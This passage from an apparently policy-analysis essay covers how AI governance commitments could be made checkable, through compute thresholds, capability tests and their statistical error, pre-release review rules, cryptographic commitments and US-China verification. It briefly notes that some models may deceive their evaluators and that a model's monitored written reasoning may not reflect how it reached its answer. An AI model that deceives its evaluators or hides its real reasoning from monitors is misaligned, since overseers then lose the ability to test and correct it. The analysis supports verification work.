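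Unlike the original promise, this one lets the company train as much as it likes, provided it gives notice. The text is verifiable by the CFIUS standard, but it is effective only if someone uses the 60 days to review the plans or prepare a response. A company that meant to slow down could add a cap, such as no more than two runs above 10^26 FLOP in 2027, and use the same counting rule and evidence.

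The company could still get around the text by declaring a dozen runs it never intended to carry out and hiding its real plans among them. A duty to report cancellations would at least reveal this practice. The company could also train repeatedly just below the threshold, as in the disputes over military exercises, though clause 3 would prevent it from combining those runs into one larger model.

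### Dates, computing thresholds and test results

A milestone can depend on a calendar date, an amount of computation or the result of a capability test. Dates are the easiest to check, but test results are the closest to what governments worry about.

| Trigger | What outsiders need to see | Likely dispute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | The text and proof of when something happened | Which event the date refers to; whether to postpone it | Models may improve faster than expected before the date |
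| Computing threshold | Chip inventories and job records | What goes into the total; measurement error | Better algorithms need less computation |
| Capability test | The test, the version tested and the score | Choice of tasks, tools and success rate | Wide error ranges; models outgrow the test |

A date needs little interpretation, although the American and Chinese texts on the two countries' dialogue already differ: one uses "by November" and the other "in November". A greater weakness is that a date stays fixed while algorithms and models improve.

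Better algorithms weaken a computing threshold too, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts research. Another remedy is to write a falling threshold into the text, here based on the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI's paper cites:

T = 10^26 ÷ 3^t FLOP

The threshold would be 3.3 × 10^25 one year after the rule began and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, which assumes that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency only doubled each year, the schedule would be more than twice as strict as intended by the end of the second year. If efficiency more than tripled each year, the schedule would be too lenient. Outsiders could check this schedule more easily than a promise to "review the threshold regularly", but inspectors would have to find smaller runs each year.

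Capability tests avoid this problem because they measure what a model can do, however efficiently its developer trained it, but their results are much less certain. Zvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes METR's estimate that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a task horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% range from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a rule applied to models with a horizon of 24 hours or more, both sides could cite this result. The required success rate affects the result even more. The horizon was under four hours at an 80% success rate and under five minutes at 99%.

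Part of the uncertainty comes from the number of tasks. If a model solves a fraction p of n independent tasks, the 95% range is roughly:

p ± 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model solves 46 of 100 tasks, its true success rate probably lies between about 36% and 56%. If the rule starts at 50%, nobody can say with confidence whether the model has reached it. Narrowing the range to two points either way would take about 2,500 tasks, and good tasks that take skilled people many hours are expensive to write. The agreement should therefore specify whether the rule applies when the range includes the threshold. A cautious rule would apply as soon as the top of the range passed the threshold, and a permissive one only when the bottom did. With a 24-hour threshold, METR's result would activate the cautious rule but not the permissive one.

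Adding more tasks to a test would not remove the other sources of error. A model may score higher when testers give it better tools, and some models may deceive their evaluators, a risk that official Chinese guidance now names. Developers also keep changing their models. Zvi reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the early version of Mythos Preview it first tested and the final one. A capability rule should identify the exact version tested and require a new test after further training.

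Secret tests also prevent outsiders from checking who falls under a rule. The June executive order told the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a classified test of AI hacking skills, Just Security explains. They will also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and should undergo government review before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models specifically for the test, so the government could reasonably keep the questions secret and still publish the procedure, the number of models tested and the deadlines.

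Because the triggers have different weaknesses, it makes sense to combine them. A computing threshold could determine which models developers must submit for testing, as in Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty, and the test could determine which models face stricter rules. A date could serve as a backstop if the parties never agreed on a test. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose specifying in advance the thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. They would have governments encourage developers that cross one to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work, though they are not certain that the benefits of such pacing would outweigh its drawbacks. Settling the response early would at least leave less to argue about in a crisis.

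### Rules on deployment

A company can deploy a model in stages, so "before release" may refer to several dates. According to Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Anthropic gave selected institutions access to Mythos in April 2026 and the wider public access only later. A duty to test the model before release could have applied to either step.

Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets developers deploy powerful models widely only after someone has evaluated the risks and judged them manageable. To make this checkable, drafters would have to define "widely", perhaps as access for more than 1,000 people outside the company or publication of the model's parameters. They would also have to specify who makes the judgement and require a dated record of it.

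Review periods need equally careful wording. In the June order, the government asked companies for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology examined a stricter framework, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate models before release. But the centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline.

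The strength of such a rule depends on the reviewer's budget. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts the American testing agency's budget at $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025. If the agency had to test that many each year, it could spend about $250,000 on each, with nothing left for other work. Treating the reviewer's silence as a refusal would prevent unexamined releases, but an understaffed agency could then hold up every model. Drafters might let the reviewer extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, if it publishes its reasons.

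Rules about release can miss a company's internal use of its own models. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, says in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that China's binding rules depend mainly on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that used a model only for its own research might have very few obligations to the regulator. If the United States and China agreed to test models "before launch", both could comply while their laboratories used their most capable models internally without any testing under the agreement.

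*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audits cover internal deployment. The difficulty in using internal deployment as a milestone is finding an event that marks when it begins. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a model helps to build its successor also needs such an event. It could be the first time a copy of the model can change the code or data of another training run. Companies control this ability through access permissions, which leave dated records that an evaluator inside the company could read.

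### Publishing a fingerprint now and the document later

A company may be willing to fix its plans in advance but not to reveal them yet. A cryptographic commitment lets it do so:

1. The company writes the document, for example its training schedule for 2027, and adds a long random number.
2. It puts the file through a public hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a fingerprint of 64 characters.
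3. It publishes the fingerprint on a known date.
4. Later it publishes the file, and anyone can calculate the fingerprint again. If someone has changed even a comma, the two won't match.

The random number prevents rivals from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only a chip count between one and a million, someone with a laptop could try every possibility in seconds.

Such a commitment would have helped with Anthropic's delay in November, when outsiders could not confirm that training would otherwise have begun that month. The company could have published a fingerprint of its schedule in the summer, then revealed the schedule when it announced the delay. But a matching fingerprint would prove only that the text had not changed since the summer. Anthropic could still have written an unrealistic schedule to get credit for missing it, or left out projects it meant to continue.

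A company could also misuse the method by publishing fingerprints of several contradictory plans and later revealing the most flattering one, or by never revealing any. A public register could deal with both problems by accepting only one fingerprint per company each quarter, setting a fixed date for publishing the document, and treating a missed date as a breach.

Governments could use the same method to declare their baselines early without immediately revealing their computing capacity. States A and B could exchange fingerprints of their full chip lists on the day of the announcement and share the lists themselves on day 180. If A had moved chips in the meantime, its list would show where they had been, but a site that A had left out from the beginning would remain hidden.

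Other cryptographic methods can prove more. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on private data and show the other that the result is correct without revealing the data. A company could commit to its job records and then prove that they add up to less than 10^26 FLOP, but this would not prove that the records were true. Mathematical results are easier to check. Anyone can download a machine-checkable proof and confirm it in minutes, because the file contains everything that needs checking. A claim about training concerns what physical machines did, which a file alone cannot show.

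### Turning goals into claims that both sides can check

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on this problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how to turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims", much as the invented company did with its pledge. It then discusses three complementary approaches to verifying such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

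An evaluator could check the 60-day declaration by reading job records and questioning staff. A cryptographic proof could show that the declared total follows from those records. Network taps or features in the chips could record what happened independently of the company's staff. Each approach could catch some failures of the others, since evaluators can overlook things, proofs depend on true records, and someone may have tampered with the equipment.

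Shih and colleagues caution that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will require more research, tests, and work with officials and companies. None of the 12 authors can commit a government, but their collaboration is some evidence that specialists from both countries can agree on how to frame the problem. Dong, who writes from Tsinghua University in Beijing, also wants proof of safety instead of promises, and objects that American institutions largely set the standards for judging American models. For China to accept a milestone, its own experts will probably need to help choose the test and examine the evidence.

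David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said of China, "We don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). This is a strong objection to a broad promise that China will slow down, since neither side could say what compliance would look like. It is weaker against a narrow claim about a particular site, such as Amodo's example that certain chips are "only being used for inference and not training". Inspectors could test that claim with power sensors and repeated computations, if those tools work at full scale.

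Some narrow-sounding rules are still hard to check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* includes a sample rule that requires keeping models' written reasoning open to monitoring. Inspectors could confirm that this reasoning exists, but they would struggle to show that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Sacks's objection is also strong for undeclared sites, since better wording doesn't help inspectors find them.
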